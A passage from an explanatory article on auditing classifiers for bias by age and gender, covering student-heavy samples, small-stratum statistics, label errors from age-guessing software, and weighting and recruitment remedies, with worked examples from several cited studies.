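| Sitting | 50% | 69% | 67% | 81% |
| Standing | 67% | 80% | 45% | 58% |
| Walking | 94% | 97% | 45% | 64% |
| Running | 93% | 88% | 73% | 70% |
| Average | 76% | 83.5% | 57.5% | 68.3% |

The student-trained classifier scored 18.5 points lower on older adults than on younger ones. Walking accounts for most of this gap, while older adults scored higher on sitting. When each age group had a classifier trained on its own members, older adults still scored about 15 points lower. Most of the gap would therefore have remained even if the developers had never used students for training, but they would have missed it if they had tested only on young people.

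Age is only one possible reason the older adults' recordings were harder to classify. The younger adults performed activities for the researchers, while the older adults wore a watch for a week of ordinary life. Only 27% of the older group's walking was leisure walking. The rest included walking the dog and shopping, and pushing a trolley moves the wrists very differently from strolling. The two groups' recordings were also labelled using different procedures. One participant in the scripted recordings was 62, and the classifiers' scores for that person were higher than the older group's but followed broadly the same pattern. This may point to an effect of age, but the evidence comes from only one person.

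In the same study, the classifiers ranked differently on younger and older adults. Khayami and colleagues trained all six designs within each age group, and scores ranged from 75.8% to 81.5% on younger adults and from 34.4% to 57.1% on older adults. A developer who chose the best design for younger adults could easily have chosen a poor one for older adults, even though every design used data from the same people.

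More varied data narrowed the gap between the age groups but did not close it. Khayami and colleagues also used a model that had first learned general patterns of movement from the UK Biobank's unlabelled wrist recordings of over 100,000 adults, 45% of them aged 65 or more. After further training on the students' labels, it scored 65.1% on older adults, compared with 38.4% for a basic classifier without the Biobank step. The gap between the age groups fell from 32.4 points to 19.3.

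Classifiers that work from language may lose less performance when applied to other groups. In *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models*, Rutowski, Shriberg and colleagues (2024) trained a model to detect depression from what younger people said. Its AUC was 0.82 for new speakers of similar ages, 0.76 for residents of a retirement community, and 0.81 for older speakers whose health was stable. The younger speakers were not specifically students, so this is evidence about age, not campus recruitment.

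Training on the target age group does not always improve predictions. In *The role of age in the relationship between brain structure and cognition*, models trained on younger people predicted older people's cognitive performance very slightly better than models trained on older people did. The correlations between predicted and actual performance were 0.099 and 0.090, respectively. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in performance between people, so neither set of models would be much use in practice.

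### The same task for students and older adults

A French study of emotion recognition has come closest to changing only the participants. For *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues (2026) recruited 52 young adults, with an average age of 21, through flyers on a Lyon campus and emails to students. The participants did memory and attention exercises with an on-screen assistant controlled by a hidden experimenter. An earlier study had put older adults through the same exercises, with the same recording set-up and labelling method.

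Annotators watched the recordings and described each participant's emotions with words such as "relaxed", "frustrated" and "surprised". They also rated how the participant seemed to judge the situation, for example how pleasant it was and how well they could cope with it. Psychologists call these judgements appraisals. The researchers then trained models to predict the emotion labels and appraisal ratings from the participants' voices, faces and words.

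The table shows how much better the results fit the view that the models had some real predictive ability than the view that they had practically none. A value of 10 means the data fit the first view ten times as well as the second, a value near 1 means they fit both about equally well, and a value well below 1 means they fit the second better.

| Trained on | Tested on | Emotion words | Appraisal ratings |
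|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Students | 7 | Over 1,000 |
| Students | Older adults | 2 | 14 |
| Older adults | Students | 0.05 | 57 |
| Older adults | Older adults | Over 100 | Over 1,000 |

Models trained on students to predict emotion words may or may not have worked on older adults, since a value of 2 is too close to 1 to tell. There is good evidence only that the word-based models trained on older adults fell to chance level on students, although Fournier and colleagues describe these models as falling to chance level across age groups. The appraisal models kept some predictive ability in both directions. What a classifier is trained to predict can therefore affect how well it works on another group, even with the same people and recordings.

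Models trained and tested within one age group generally did better on the older adults than on the students. The researchers think this is because the students' expressions varied more. An audit on students alone would have made these models look worse than they were for older adults, which is the opposite of what happened in the invented city.

Because the task, equipment and labelling method stayed the same, the difference in participants is a more plausible explanation here than in the smartwatch or anxiety studies. But the groups differed in more than age. Some of the older adults had mild cognitive impairment, and the young group came from a campus. The researchers had no comparison group of 21-year-olds who had never gone to university, so they can't tell how much of the difference comes from being young and how much from being a student.

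## What an audit by age and gender can and cannot detect

A classifier can do worse, about as well, or better on older people than on students, so it makes sense to report its results separately by age and gender. This breakdown works well for detecting a large difference between two groups that both contain many people, but much less well for showing that there is no difference. In a student sample, the groups that matter most for the rest of the population also tend to be nearly empty.

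### Large gaps and refuted claims

An audit by age and gender can easily detect very large gaps between groups. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) examines models that use survey answers to screen people for cardiovascular disease. One model had a true positive rate of 84% overall, but the rate differed by about 60 percentage points between age bands. A second model, built with a different method, had a 59-point gap. Cardiovascular disease is more common in older people, so a single cut-off score probably flagged most older patients and missed many younger ones. Giving each age band its own cut-off reduced the first model's gap to 7 points, but the share of healthy people it correctly cleared fell from 68% to 56%.

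Breaking results down by both age and gender can also expose a gap that changes direction. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of program on different collections of photographs to label faces as female or male. The table shows the share of women's faces labelled female and of men's faces labelled male.

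| Age | UTKFace photographs: women | UTKFace photographs: men | FairFace photographs: women | FairFace photographs: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 89.1% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| 40–49 | 79.5% | 91.0% | 72.4% | 83.5% |
| 60–69 | 68.0% | 93.5% | 57.9% | 88.4% |

An auditor who tested only people in their twenties would have concluded that the program was better at recognising women than men. For people in their sixties, it was worse at recognising women, by 25.5 points with one collection and 30.5 with the other. Because the reversal appeared with both collections, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

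Either result is enough to refute a claim that the program works equally well for everyone, even if the sample isn't representative. Suppose the laboratory in the invented city tested 1,000 female and 1,000 male students, and the classifier was right for 95% of the women and 80% of the men. The claim would be false whatever happened among the other 900,000 adults, because "everyone" includes students. An audit that finds no gap supports a claim only about the kind of people tested, with a precision that depends on how many were tested, and the classifier may still fail for others.

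In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested auditing methods on artificial patient records and list three possible explanations for an audit that finds no disparity: there is none, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect one. The result looks the same in each case. With a student sample, it is also possible that the people the classifier fails were never tested.

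### How many people a stratum needs

The laboratory's 2,000 volunteers include 20 women over 40. Suppose the classifier labels all 20 correctly. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, explain how to find the highest rate of side effects that is compatible with seeing none in a small trial, and the same calculation works for a classifier's errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n correct labels in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for e gives

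e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a classifier makes no errors on 20 women over 40, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate for that group is 13.9%. A classifier that was wrong for 14% of women over 40 would still classify all 20 correctly about one time in 20.

A common shortcut for the upper limit, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of people, which here gives 15%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule also works within age and gender subgroups. The laboratory would need to test 59 women without an error to bring the upper limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

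The true positive rate is harder to estimate precisely because only about four of the 20 are drowsy. Even if the classifier catches all four, it could still miss up to 53% of drowsy women over 40.

Comparing two strata takes more people than checking one, because both figures contain random error. Researchers often plan for a test that raises a false alarm in 5% of audits when there is no gap (a 5% significance level) and detects a real gap of a chosen size in 80% of audits (80% power). With those settings, telling 90% accuracy from 80% takes about 199 people in each stratum. A formula that Roy and colleagues use gives nearly the same answer:

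smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of people in the smaller stratum who count towards the measure, and p is a typical rate for the two strata. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. The table uses a typical accuracy of 85%.

| People in each stratum | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 20 | 32 points |
| 50 | 20 points |
| 199 | 10 points |
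| 800 | 5 points |
| 5,000 | 2 points |

An auditor needs four times as many people to detect a gap half as large. The formula is only a rough guide with 20 people in each stratum, but it implies that an auditor would detect a real 10-point gap in about one audit in seven.

Reaching these numbers with a student sample requires recruiting far more people. If women over 40 and men over 40 each make up 1% of participants, the laboratory needs about 20,000 participants to get 199 in each group. To compare true positive rates, it needs 199 drowsy people in each group. If a fifth of each group is drowsy, that takes about 100,000 participants, which is every student in the city. Even then, the participants over 40 would all be mature students, who may not represent other people their age.

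*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows by simulation that a gap is much harder to detect in a small group. A planted 15-point gap was detected in about 95% of runs when the group had 120 people and in about 9% when it had five.

If a group is too small, no audit result for it can be conclusive. Suppose a classifier labels half of all participants drowsy, but labels all four members of one group drowsy. The chance of this happening without any bias is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the significance boundary for a range of group sizes and warns that a group of a few people may not provide conclusive evidence, however large the disparity looks.

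Roy and colleagues created artificial records for 16 diseases and compared a model's true and false positive rates across four age groups. The larger of the two gaps averaged 11.3 points, but it was not statistically significant for any disease. The smallest age group had only about 30 people who were ill, so by the formula the researchers could reliably detect only gaps of at least 33 points. They conclude that the lack of significance is not evidence that the model treats age groups alike.

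In the same experiment, a gap of 27.4 points between racial groups was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases, while a gap of 18.5 points by food security was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine ill people, compared with 123 in the smaller food-security group. The formula doesn't predict every result. The gap by disability was significant for all 16 diseases even though it was 9.5 points, below its calculated limit of 17.

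*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a very small group as unresolved if the test finds nothing. An auditor who suspects harm to such a group can look for other evidence, such as which features the classifier uses and how an organisation has applied its decisions.

### Gaps that chance creates

Small strata can also make a classifier look less fair than it is. Auditors who compare several groups often report the best result minus the worst. On average, this difference overstates the true gap, even when the classifier treats every group alike.

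If a classifier has the same true accuracy for women and men, and each audit tests equal numbers of both, random error will put women ahead in some audits and men ahead in others, so the difference averages zero. But an auditor who reports only the size of the gap ignores its direction, so the gaps no longer cancel out, and the expected gap is about 1.13 standard errors of one group's figure. With four equal-sized groups, the expected gap between the highest and lowest figures rises to 2.06 standard errors, because more groups mean more chances of an unusually high or low figure. With eight groups, it is 2.85.

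Splitting the same participants into more groups also makes each group smaller, so the standard error rises. In the table, a classifier is right for exactly 90% of people in every group, and the auditor tests 800 people in all.

| Breakdown | People in each group | Standard error | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sexes | 400 | 1.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Four age bands | 200 | 2.1 points | 4.4 points |
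| Four age bands for each sex | 100 | 3.0 points | 8.5 points |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this kind of inflation in all six summaries of group differences they tested. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model is less fair across languages than across age bands merely because there are more languages.

Their basic correction subtracts the part of the variation that chance would produce:

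corrected variance = variance between the groups' results − average squared standard error

Suppose four age bands of 200 people each have accuracies of 93%, 91%, 89% and 87%. The variance between them is 6.7, and subtracting the average squared standard error of 4.5 leaves 2.2. This correction for sampling error reduces the estimated standard deviation between age bands from 2.6 percentage points to 1.5.

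Lum and colleagues applied a fuller version of this correction to a classifier that predicts income. The smallest of the eight age groups in its test data contained 0.1% of the records. Before correction, the 95% intervals indicated real differences in the true positive rate by age and race, but after correction the intervals included zero.

The inflation is greatest when the true gap is close to zero, which can hide a change for the worse. Ceross and Zhu give an example with 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other. If both groups have a true positive rate of 50%, the measured gap averages 2 points. If the true gap is 5 points, the measured gap averages 5.04. An update that widened the gap from zero to 5 points would therefore appear, on average, to widen it by only 3 points. Averaging ten such audits would make the estimate less variable, but it would still be centred on 3.

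Testing many strata separately also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An auditor who finds a single bad stratum should adjust the test for the number of comparisons or retest that stratum on new people before treating the result as a refutation.

Even with thousands of records, an audit may not settle whether a classifier passes if the gap between groups is close to the pass mark. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used 20,000 census records to audit a language model's predictions of who was employed. The model passed if its selection rates for women and men differed by no more than 5 percentage points. It failed with a gap of 5.7 points, then passed with a gap of 4.2 when the researchers ran it with less precise arithmetic. Whenever such a change reversed a result, the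 range of random error included the pass mark.

### Why recordings do not count as people

The calculations so far assume that each result comes from a different person. When a dataset contains many recordings of each participant, the classifier's results for one person tend to be alike. If it mistakes someone's heavy eyelids for drowsiness in one clip, it will probably do so in the next. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent results the recordings are worth:

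effective number = km / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where k is the number of people, m the number of recordings of each, and r the correlation between the results for two recordings of the same person. Suppose a stratum has 10 women with 1,000 clips each, and r is 0.3. The 10,000 clips are worth about 33 independent results. With a million clips of each woman, the answer would still be 33.

If the stratum of men were the same, an auditor who counted each clip as a separate person would expect to detect an accuracy gap as small as 1.4 points, but the smallest detectable gap is about 25 points.

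### An audit with nine students in the test set

A study of student attention shows how these problems combine. It uses DIPSER, a dataset for training programs to estimate how attentive a student is. To build it, Marquez-Carpintero, Suescun-Ferrandiz and colleagues (2025) recorded three existing groups of students in the Faculty of Education at the University of Alicante in Spain. During lectures, tests, presentations and other activities, a camera at each desk filmed the student's face while a smartwatch recorded heart rate and movement. Experts later rated each student's attention from 1 to 5. The dataset contains over 1.3 million images.

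In *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation*, Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained models on these data to predict the experts' ratings. They counted 57 students, although Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues list 54. They used 39 for training, nine for validation (choosing the models' settings) and nine for the final test.

The test set contains 15,636 ten-second samples from nine students, six women and three men. A new sample begins every second, so neighbouring samples share nine of their ten seconds. The four age bands, from youngest to oldest, contain three, two, three and one of these students. The researchers dropped ethnicity from the audit because software had classified about 95% of the 57 students as white, leaving about three in all other categories combined.

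The best model's predictions were wrong by 0.283 points on average, compared with 0.312 for always guessing the average rating in the training data. Its average error differed by 0.015 points between women and men, and by 0.126 points between the age bands with the lowest and highest error.

The age gap of 0.126 is large relative to the average error of 0.283, but it compares one student with two or three others. The lowest error, about 0.20, was for the only student in the oldest band, and the highest, 0.328, was for one of the two middle bands. If the oldest student had not been recorded, the audit would have had no result for anyone over 26.

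Fragkiadakis and colleagues point out that the age and gender gaps may differ partly because the audit compares four age groups but only two gender groups. With groups of equal size, that alone would nearly double the gap expected by chance, and the age groups here are also smaller than the gender groups, which increases it further.

The researchers then tried to make the model fairer by adding a penalty during training that grew with the gap between the highest and lowest group errors. They chose the penalty's strength based on results from the nine validation students, allowing only a small rise in overall error.

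| | Validation students: without penalty | Validation students: with penalty | Test students: without penalty | Test students: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Age gap | 0.105 | 0.093 | 0.126 | 0.150 |

The penalty cut the gender gap by three-quarters among the validation students, but both gaps grew among the test students, probably because the researchers had chosen a setting that happened to suit nine particular people. When they repeated the experiment with ten other splits of the students, the penalty narrowed the age gap in nine validation sets but only two test sets. It narrowed the gender gap in six validation sets and three test sets.

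Each figure in the table is an average of ten training runs. The gender gap on the test students had a standard deviation of 0.016 across runs, about as large as the gap. The runs differ only in the random numbers used in training, so this spread does not measure how the result would change with a different set of nine students. Fragkiadakis and colleagues conclude that a fairness improvement in validation should not be assumed to carry over to new people, and they call for larger and better balanced samples.

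### Age and gender guessed by software

The ages and genders in DIPSER are also uncertain. For privacy reasons, Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues estimated them from pictures with a program called MiVOLO instead of using official records. Some of the estimates look wrong, because everyone was at university, but the dataset's charts list 16-year-olds and the youngest age band in the attention study starts at 13.

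*MiVOLO* (Kuprashevich and Tolstykh, 2023) defines the gender estimate as a guess at biological sex, with two possible answers. The estimate therefore can't identify a non-binary student, and it may misclassify a student whose appearance doesn't fit the patterns the program uses to tell the sexes apart.

Age is harder to judge from a picture. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh had ten people guess the age of each person in a set of test photographs. When they checked such guesses against known ages, the best way of combining them was still off by 3.5 years on average. For one photograph of a 53-year-old actress, the guesses were off by an average of 16 years. MiVOLO was more accurate than people for most ages, but one of the age bands in the attention study runs only from 20 to 22, so a small error can put a student in the wrong group. Fragkiadakis and colleagues averaged the estimates across each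 student's images, which reduces random variation between images but doesn't correct the error for a student who always looks young.

Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller because they mix the groups. Suppose a classifier is right for 75% of women and 85% of men, the groups are equally large, and software mislabels 10% of each. Accuracy is then 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 85% = 76% for the people labelled "women" and 84% for those labelled "men", so the measured gap is 8 points instead of 10.

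*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) derives this mixing effect for audits that infer race from names and addresses. The paper shows that the effect can shrink measured gaps even when most labels are right, and that the same reasoning applies to other group labels.

Errors in guessed ages especially distort the results for small groups. Suppose age-guessing software correctly labels all 40 of a laboratory's volunteers who are over 40, but also labels 3% of the 1,960 younger ones as over 40. The software is right for 97% of the volunteers, yet 59 of the 99 people in its "over 40" group are younger. If the classifier being audited is right for 80% of the volunteers who are really over 40 and 95% of the younger ones, its measured accuracy for the "over 40" group is about 89%, and the measured gap between the age groups is 6 points instead of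 15.

Labelling errors can also create a gap. Suppose instead that the classifier is right for 95% of volunteers at every age, but glare on glasses causes errors in both the age-estimation software and the classifier. The software places the same 59 young people in the "over 40" group, and the classifier is right for only 57% of them. The "over 40" group's measured accuracy is then about 72%, compared with 96% for everyone else. This 24-point gap arises because the classifier is less accurate for people with glare, and it has nothing to do with age.

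Xin and colleagues found a related pattern in car insurance data from North Carolina. Errors in the inferred race labels varied with the racial mix and wealth of an area and were linked to insurance prices. As a result, the measured disparities could be too small or too large.

In simulations, *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) found that larger samples reduced random error but left the bias from inferred labels unchanged. For small groups, random error was likely to be the bigger problem. This was probably also true of the attention study, which had only nine test students.

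An auditor who knows how often the software is wrong can adjust for its errors. *Fairness is in the details* (2025), an audit of face datasets, compares results by age and gender with and without this adjustment.

Leaving out people whose age or gender is unknown can introduce another error. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that in some settings missing labels are more common in one group than another. If older volunteers are more likely to leave the age question blank, excluding those who do shrinks an already small group, and the older volunteers who remain may differ from those left out.

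### What the breakdown leaves out

An audit can miss several kinds of failure even when its labels are correct and the strata it tests are well filled. The simplest is a failure in an empty stratum. That stratum cannot affect the best-minus-worst gap, so an auditor who tests nobody from the worst-served group gets a smaller gap. Bahiru and colleagues had no results for people aged 0–2 or 70 and over from the programs trained on UTKFace and FairFace. They attribute this to missing age groups in the datasets, although Kuprashevich and Tolstykh list both groups among FairFace's age categories. Ceross and Zhu mark an audit as insufficient if a stratum it needs is empty, and report the full range of possible values.

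A wide age band can hide a failure among some of its members. Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of people aged 40 to 75 and 65% of people over 75. If a tenth of the "over 40" stratum is over 75, the classifier's accuracy for that stratum is 92%, and few auditors would see a problem. In the attention study, the oldest band runs from 26 to 44 and contains only one student, who represents everyone in that 18-year range.

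Separate breakdowns by age and by gender can both look perfect even when the combinations of age and gender do not. In this example, each of the four combinations contains the same number of people.

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 97% | 87% | 92% |
| Over 40 | 87% | 97% | 92% |
| All ages | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Checking combinations of attributes quickly leaves very few people in some groups. In the income data that Lum and colleagues used, many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person. In the artificial records that Roy and colleagues created, the largest gap, 70 points, was between combinations of race and insurance type, but the smallest of these groups had about three ill people. They had not planned a significance test for combinations, so they did not count this gap as a finding.

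A breakdown by age and gender also misses failures linked to traits that nobody recorded. A drowsiness classifier might fail for people who take sedating medication or work nights, and these people could be spread evenly across the strata. Even when a trait is recorded, the people sampled in a stratum may be unusual for that group, as the laboratory's mature students are for their age.

All these comparisons assume that the reference answers are correct. The attention study used the experts' average rating as the reference and left out the students' self-ratings. If the experts tended to underrate students who look down to take notes, a model that did the same would have a low error for those students, and the audit would miss the bias. The drowsiness audit can have the opposite problem. If people over 60 react more slowly even when fully awake, the reaction-time test will wrongly record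 some of them as drowsy. The audit would then count the classifier's correct "alert" labels for them as errors and show an age gap caused by the test.

Finally, the size of a gap doesn't show its cause, which could be poor training, faulty labels or a different mix of easy and hard cases. Roy and colleagues tested an automatic method for determining whether a disparity came from the model or from bad labels. It classified all 144 cases correctly when they gave it the features that stood in for group membership. When they gave it the wrong features, it missed all 48 cases in which the model caused the disparity, and its output contained no warning of the error.

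## Correcting the sample by weighting and targeted recruitment

A laboratory that has tested mostly students can count its few other participants more heavily, which is called weighting. It can also recruit the people it is missing. Weighting takes almost no extra work, but it cannot supply results for people the laboratory has not tested.

### Weighting step by step

Suppose the laboratory in the invented city lets anyone take part, and tests 980 students and 20 other adults. The classifier is right for 931 of the students (95%) and 16 of the others (80%), so its raw accuracy is 94.7%.

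To weight this sample, the laboratory sorts the participants into types and looks up each type's share of the city's population in the census. It divides that share by the type's share of the sample, which gives the weight of each person of that type. It then recalculates the results by adding up weights instead of counting people.

| | Students | Other adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
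| Share of the sample | 98% | 2% | 100% |
| Share of the city | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Weight of each person | 0.102 | 45 | |
| Total weight | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Weight of those labelled correctly | 95 | 720 | 815 |

The weighted accuracy is 815 / 1,000, or 81.5%, the true figure for the city. The two match only because the classifier happened to be right for exactly 80% of the 20 other adults. One more mistake among them would have lowered the estimate to 77%, since each of the 20 counts as much as 441 students.

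A formula named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish measures what such unequal weights cost:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 40,510, or about 25. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 66% to 97%. Weighting corrects the bias in the laboratory's estimate but widens the interval. Testing another 9,000 students would leave the effective sample size at about 25, while testing another 80 non-students would raise it to about 123.

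Kish's formula measures only the precision lost to unequal weights, whereas the effective sample size of 8 in the earlier example of 10,000 students also accounted for bias. A high effective sample size from Kish's formula is therefore not evidence that the weights have removed the bias.

### A weighted true positive rate

Kallus and Zhou extend the method to the error rates that a fairness audit compares. They define a person's weight as the chance that someone with the same recorded features belongs to the target population, divided by the chance that such a person is in the data. For women, the formula is then

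weighted true positive rate = total weight of drowsy women labelled drowsy / total weight of all drowsy women

The auditor does the same for men, and uses alert people instead of drowsy ones to get the false positive rate. Multiplying every woman's weight by the same number would not change the women's error rates, because the number cancels. The auditor therefore needs to know which kinds of women are over-represented among the women in the sample, but not whether the sample has too many women overall.

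Weighting causes more trouble for gaps between groups than it did for accuracy. Suppose half of the students and half of the non-students are women, and a fifth of the women in each group are drowsy. The sample then has 98 drowsy female students, with a total weight of 10, and two drowsy female non-students, with a total weight of 90. If the classifier catches 90% of the drowsy female students, the weighted detection rate for women is 9%, 54% or 99%, depending on whether it catches neither, one or both of the non-students. A gap calculated from that rate is too unreliable to publish.

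How an auditor estimates the weights depends on the available records. A bank may keep the applications it rejected, so it can model each applicant's chance of approval and use the reciprocal as the weight. A laboratory that recruits with posters has no list of the people who saw them and didn't volunteer, so it needs a separate source, such as a census, that describes the target population's features, though not who was drowsy.

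### What weighting requires

The first requirement is overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the target population has some chance of being in the sample. If the 20 other adults had not taken part, their share of the sample would be zero and their weight would be 0.90 / 0, which is undefined. No matter how the laboratory weighted the 980 students, the estimate would still be an average of students' results.

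Software may not report an error. Suppose the laboratory tests 1,000 students, 20 of them over 40, and weights them only by age. People over 40 make up 45% of the city, so each older student gets a weight of 22.5 and each younger one a weight of 0.56. The weighted sample matches the census on age, and Kish's formula gives a respectable effective sample size of 96. Weighting has hidden the lack of overlap without correcting it, and the weighted accuracy is still 95% because the classifier is right for 95% of students at every age.

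Selection must also depend only on features that the auditor has recorded and used in the weights. Kallus and Zhou require participation to be unrelated to the true answer among people with the same recorded features, and their proof assumes that the classifier uses only those features. The city's classifier uses video, which contains far more information than census categories, so the laboratory also needs participation to be unrelated to whether the classifier labels people correctly, among people of the same type.

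The 20 other adults could easily violate that condition. They had a free afternoon and a reason to be near the campus, and perhaps they slept well. If the classifier were right for 18 of them instead of 16, the weights would be the same, but the weighted accuracy would be 90.5%, 9 points too high.

Recording more features makes this condition easier to believe but overlap harder to achieve. If the laboratory weighted by sex and five age bands as well as student status, it would have ten types of non-student with an average of two people in each, and some types would probably be empty.

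### When a few people carry most of the weight

One remedy is to cap the weights. Kallus and Zhou allowed no weight above 10 in their study of New York police stops. In the city, a cap of 10 would reduce the total weight of the other adults from 900 to 200. The estimate would then be (95 + 160) / 300, or 85%.

That is 3.5 points too high, but the standard error falls from about 8 points to 6, so the typical error, which combines the two, falls from 8 points to 7. A cap can therefore make an estimate more accurate even though it adds bias. An auditor who uses one should check how much the estimate changes without it.

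### Using census totals or individual records

Statistical offices often publish totals instead of individual records. Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026), in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, adapt entropy balancing to this case. Entropy balancing keeps the weights as nearly equal as possible while making the sample's averages match the published ones. Like ordinary weighting, it works only if everyone has a positive chance of taking part.

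Matching the published averages may not be enough. Suppose a census reports that half of a city's adults are women and half are over 40, but gives no figures for combinations of sex and age. A sample contains 400 younger women, 100 older women, 100 younger men and 400 older men. The sample already matches both averages, so entropy balancing gives everyone a weight of 1.

A classifier that is right for 97% of younger women and older men, and for 87% of older women and younger men, would have an accuracy of 95% in this sample. If the four combinations are equally common in the city, its true accuracy would be 92%, and the analyst could not detect the error from the published totals. Sheng and colleagues offer a more flexible method that lets the analyst specify how the sample and the population differ. The analyst can estimate at most one more unknown than there are published averages, so this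 method is also limited when the census publishes little.

An auditor who has individual records from the target population can combine weighting with prediction. The auditor builds a model that predicts how often the classifier is right for each kind of person and averages those predictions over the population. The auditor then adds to this the weighted average of the model's errors (actual accuracy minus predicted accuracy) in the tested sample.

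Suppose the model predicts 90% accuracy for everyone in the invented city. This is 5 points too low for students and 10 points too high for other adults, so the weighted correction is 0.10 × 5 − 0.90 × 10 = −8.5 points. Adding this to 90% gives 81.5%, which is correct despite the poor model because the weights are good. If the model's predictions were correct for each type, the estimate would also be correct with poor weights, because the model's errors would average zero within each type. But if only students had taken part, the laboratory would have no data to estimate the 80% accuracy for other adults.

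### Quotas and why volunteers remain unusual

Targeted recruitment can provide the missing data. The simplest kind is a quota, in which the laboratory keeps recruiting until it has a set number of people in each stratum, so that no stratum is empty or thin.

Merely inviting a wider range of people may not correct a sample. *ILSH* (2023), a dataset of photographs of human heads, publicised its study to different age and gender groups. Of the 52 people who took part, 37 were in their twenties, only four were 60 or over, and two-thirds were men.

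A quota can ensure that a sample includes enough older people, but it does not make the volunteers typical of their age group. Suppose a laboratory sets a quota of 200 people over 60. Half of the city's over-60s go out most days, and the classifier is right for 90% of them. It is right for 70% of the other half, so its true accuracy for over-60s is 80%. If those who go out most days are four times as likely to volunteer as the others, they fill 160 of the 200 places, and the measured accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%.

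A quota of 2,000 would give the same 86%. Weighting by age would not help either, because the sample already has the right number of people over 60. Pollsters in 1948 went wrong because of the same weakness.

If the laboratory had asked volunteers how often they went out, and knew the answer for the whole city, it could weight the active volunteers by 0.625 and the others by 2.5. This would bring the estimate back to 80%, with an effective sample size of 128. Weighting can correct only for differences that were recorded.

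Choosing recruitment sites has the same limitation. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (Borza, Estornell and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm for recruiting through many hospitals, schools or offices. Before each round, it estimates who would respond at each site and picks the sites that would bring the dataset closest to a target mix. In tests with 20 sites and 50 rounds of 40 people, a version that could divide each round between sites generally came closest to the target. It did worse when some groups were much more likely than others to respond. The target covered only average demographics, so even an exact match would not show that the people recruited from each group were typical of that group.

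### Oversampling small groups and checking with a random sample

When a laboratory can draw people at random, it can sample more heavily from a small group. Suppose people over 75 make up 10% of the city, and the classifier is right for 68% of them and 83% of everyone younger. A simple random sample of 1,000 adults would include about 100 people over 75, and the standard error of the accuracy gap would be 4.8 percentage points. Drawing 500 people from each age group would reduce the standard error to 2.7 points.

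Borza and colleagues describe equal numbers as an efficient way to measure differences when the make-up of the population is unknown. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) similarly argues that reliable audits of many groups need uniform information across them. But the laboratory must correct for the equal numbers before it reports a figure for the whole city. The unweighted accuracy is 75.5%, 6 points too low. Weighting people over 75 by 0.2 and everyone else by 1.8 gives the correct figure of 81.5%.

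Omitting the weighting can distort a gap between groups. In one experiment in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), several auditors each drew 300 queries per round from their own pool of records, regardless of the pool's size. Small pools therefore counted as much as large ones, and the combined estimate put the difference in selection rates between Christians and Muslims at 15.7 percentage points, compared with 22.8 in the full data.

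A laboratory that already has a large student sample can use a small random sample of non-students to check it. Suppose the classifier is right for 95% of 10,000 students but only 80% of 100 randomly drawn non-students. The standard error of the non-students' accuracy is 4 points, so the 15-point difference is too large to attribute to chance. With only 20 non-students, the standard error would be 9 points and the same difference would be inconclusive.

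Combining the two samples gives an estimated city-wide accuracy of 81.5% for the classifier, with a standard error of 3.6 points. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 100 non-students, so the large sample of 10,000 students adds little precision to the city-wide estimate, though it is useful for comparing groups of students. If 40 of the 100 non-students refuse to take part, the selection problem returns on a smaller scale, because the 60 who agree may differ from the 40 who refuse.

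### What balanced benchmarks provide

Several teams have built public datasets for fairness audits, and people often call such datasets representative. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that this word has several meanings. A sample may contain typical members of a group, match the population's proportions, or include everyone, and a dataset can be representative in one of these senses but not another.

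Meta's *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) tests programs that find and classify people in photographs, using pictures of people who matched 52 categories, such as nurse, guitarist or backpacker. *AI-Face* (Lin, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset for testing detectors of artificially generated faces, and SCDF provides one for testing detectors of synthetic voices.

| | FACET | AI-Face | SCDF |
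|---|---|---|---|
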